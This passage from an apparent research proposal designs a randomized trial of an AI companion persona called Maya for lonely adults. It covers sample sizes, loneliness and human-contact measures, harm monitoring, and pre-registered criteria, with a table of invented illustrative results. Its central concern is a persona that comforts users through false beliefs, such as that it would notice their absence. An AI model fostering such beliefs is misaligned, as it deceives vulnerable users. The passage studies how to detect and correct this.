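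By the same formula, the Canadian trial, with about 99 students per group, was large enough to detect an SMD of 0.40 but not 0.20, so it may have missed a small advantage of the chatbot over the journal. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot with 60 Afghan women that compared GPT-4 instructed to be a supportive listener, ordinary GPT-4 and a waiting list. Those groups are close to three of the five proposed here, but with 20 women in each, the pilot could reliably detect only a very large effect, an SMD of about 0.89 or more.

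#### Showing that honesty costs little

A trial may find no significant difference because it was too small, so that result doesn't rule out a loss from disclosure. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, say 0.15, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. This is called a non-inferiority trial. If the true loss is zero, the same formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.15², or about 700 people per group. If the true loss is 0.05, it is only 0.10 below the limit, and the trial needs 1,570 people per group.

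*Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?* (Druart, Longsworth and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial of this kind, in which 126 healthy volunteers would put a hand in freezing water after using a placebo cream. By the formula, 63 people per group can rule out only a loss of about 0.5, which is more than the average benefit of an open-label placebo. The design should do somewhat better because it first adjusts the time in the water to each person's pain.

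Researchers would have to deceive 700 lonely people to show that the AI label itself reduces the benefit by less than 0.15 over 12 weeks. With 700 people in each honest group, they could instead show that adding the rationale, with its discouraging evidence, reduces the benefit by less than 0.15 compared with the label alone.

Five groups of 700 make 3,500 people, almost exactly the number in the two studies by Kirk and colleagues. If a tenth drop out, the trial has to recruit about 3,900. Adjusting for people's starting loneliness would make the estimates more precise, so about half as many people would be enough if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.7.

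### What to measure

*Loneliness and distress.* Kirk and colleagues used an eight-question loneliness scale and a four-question scale for depression and anxiety. Participants could answer both at the start, after 4 and 12 weeks, and after six months, always before the evening's session so that the scores don't just reflect a brief lift in mood from a recent chat. Once people on the waiting list have chosen another option, guided writing is the only comparison without AI.

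*Human contact.* Maya could make the man less lonely but also less likely to ring his sister. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 US adults and a group without AI, but it relied on surveys to measure how much time people spent with others. With permission, a phone can count calls and messages without recording their content, although it would miss visits. Researchers could also offer everyone a texting partner at the end and count how many accept and keep it up. In the Canadian study, students who had texted another student were the most likely to carry on.

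Participants could report separation distress by answering Kirk and colleagues' weekly question about sadness, which seems to reflect attachment. In their study, people who later chose to say goodbye to the AI averaged 65.6 out of 100 on this question, while those who left at once averaged 35.9. The writing group should answer a matching question about the journal, because people can miss any routine.

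Some questions about users' beliefs have a right answer, such as whether Maya would notice if the user stopped writing, or who can read the chats. For questions without one, such as Kirk and colleagues' "Can AI experience feelings or emotions?", researchers can only compare the answers of Maya's users with those of the other groups. All these questions should wait until week 12, because asking a user whether Maya would notice his absence is itself a kind of reminder.

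The researchers also have to watch for harm. Birk and colleagues want trials to specify in advance what counts as an adverse event, how staff will monitor for it, and when they will step in. Monitoring can make conversations less natural. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) explains that its researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to read the chats, so that people would write freely. In a trial of lonely people, staff should be able to spot a crisis from the first day, and participants should know that, even if they write less openly as a result.

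### Correcting the belief

If Maya's users are less lonely but many mistakenly believe Maya would notice if they left, the researchers need to know whether the relief depends on that belief. Comparing users who believe it with users who don't would repeat the error of De Freitas and colleagues, because the two groups differ in other ways.

A second random choice avoids this. After the questions in week 12, half of the 1,400 people with Maya would see a plain message:

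> Maya does nothing between your chats and won't notice if you stop writing.

The other half would see the message four weeks later, after everyone had rated their loneliness again. With 700 people in each group, the researchers could rule out a loss of 0.15. The message might also hurt people who already knew what it said. If they became as lonely as the people it corrected, the false belief would not explain the loss. An ethics committee would have to accept that some people would stay mistaken for another month, though nobody would lie to them.

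### Success, failure and false comfort

The researchers should publish their rules before they see any results, or they could call almost any outcome a success. Maya could pass if the trial met four conditions:

1. The confidence interval for the benefit over the waiting list lies entirely above 0.10, which is about how much regular ChatGPT users gained by giving it up for two weeks.
2. Human contact falls by less than 0.15 standard deviations, if at all.
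3. False beliefs are less than 10 percentage points more common with Maya than with the plain assistant.
4. The correction costs less than 0.15.

The last three conditions also apply to the whole confidence interval. Maya would fail if the interval for the benefit lay entirely below 0.20. These invented results show how the rules would work:

| | Success | Failure | Benefit through false belief |
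|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit over the waiting list (SMD) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) |
| Change in human contact compared with the waiting list (SMD) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.10) | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10) |
| Think the AI would notice if they left, with Maya and with the assistant | 9% and 7% | 9% and 7% | 36% and 8% |
| Benefit lost after the correction (SMD) | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |

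The persona in the last column would pass an ordinary trial, and its users really are less lonely. But they lose most of the benefit when they learn the truth, so its designer should find and remove whatever misleads them, then test the persona again. If false beliefs were just as common but users kept the full benefit after being corrected, the designer could remove the cause of those beliefs without making anyone lonelier.

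Even a successful test might not justify using Maya. If guided writing worked as well, a notebook would be cheaper, and no company would have a reason to keep the man subscribed. If the plain assistant worked as well, the provider could drop the persona.

Many results would fall between success and failure. Suppose Maya's true benefit is 0.25, the correction does no harm, and Maya does not reduce human contact. With 700 people per group, Maya has about an 80% chance of meeting each of the three conditions, but only about a 51% chance of meeting all three if the chances are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With about 930 people per group, the chance of meeting all three rises to 73%. A provider whose persona narrowly misses one condition should therefore call the result inconclusive and run a larger trial.
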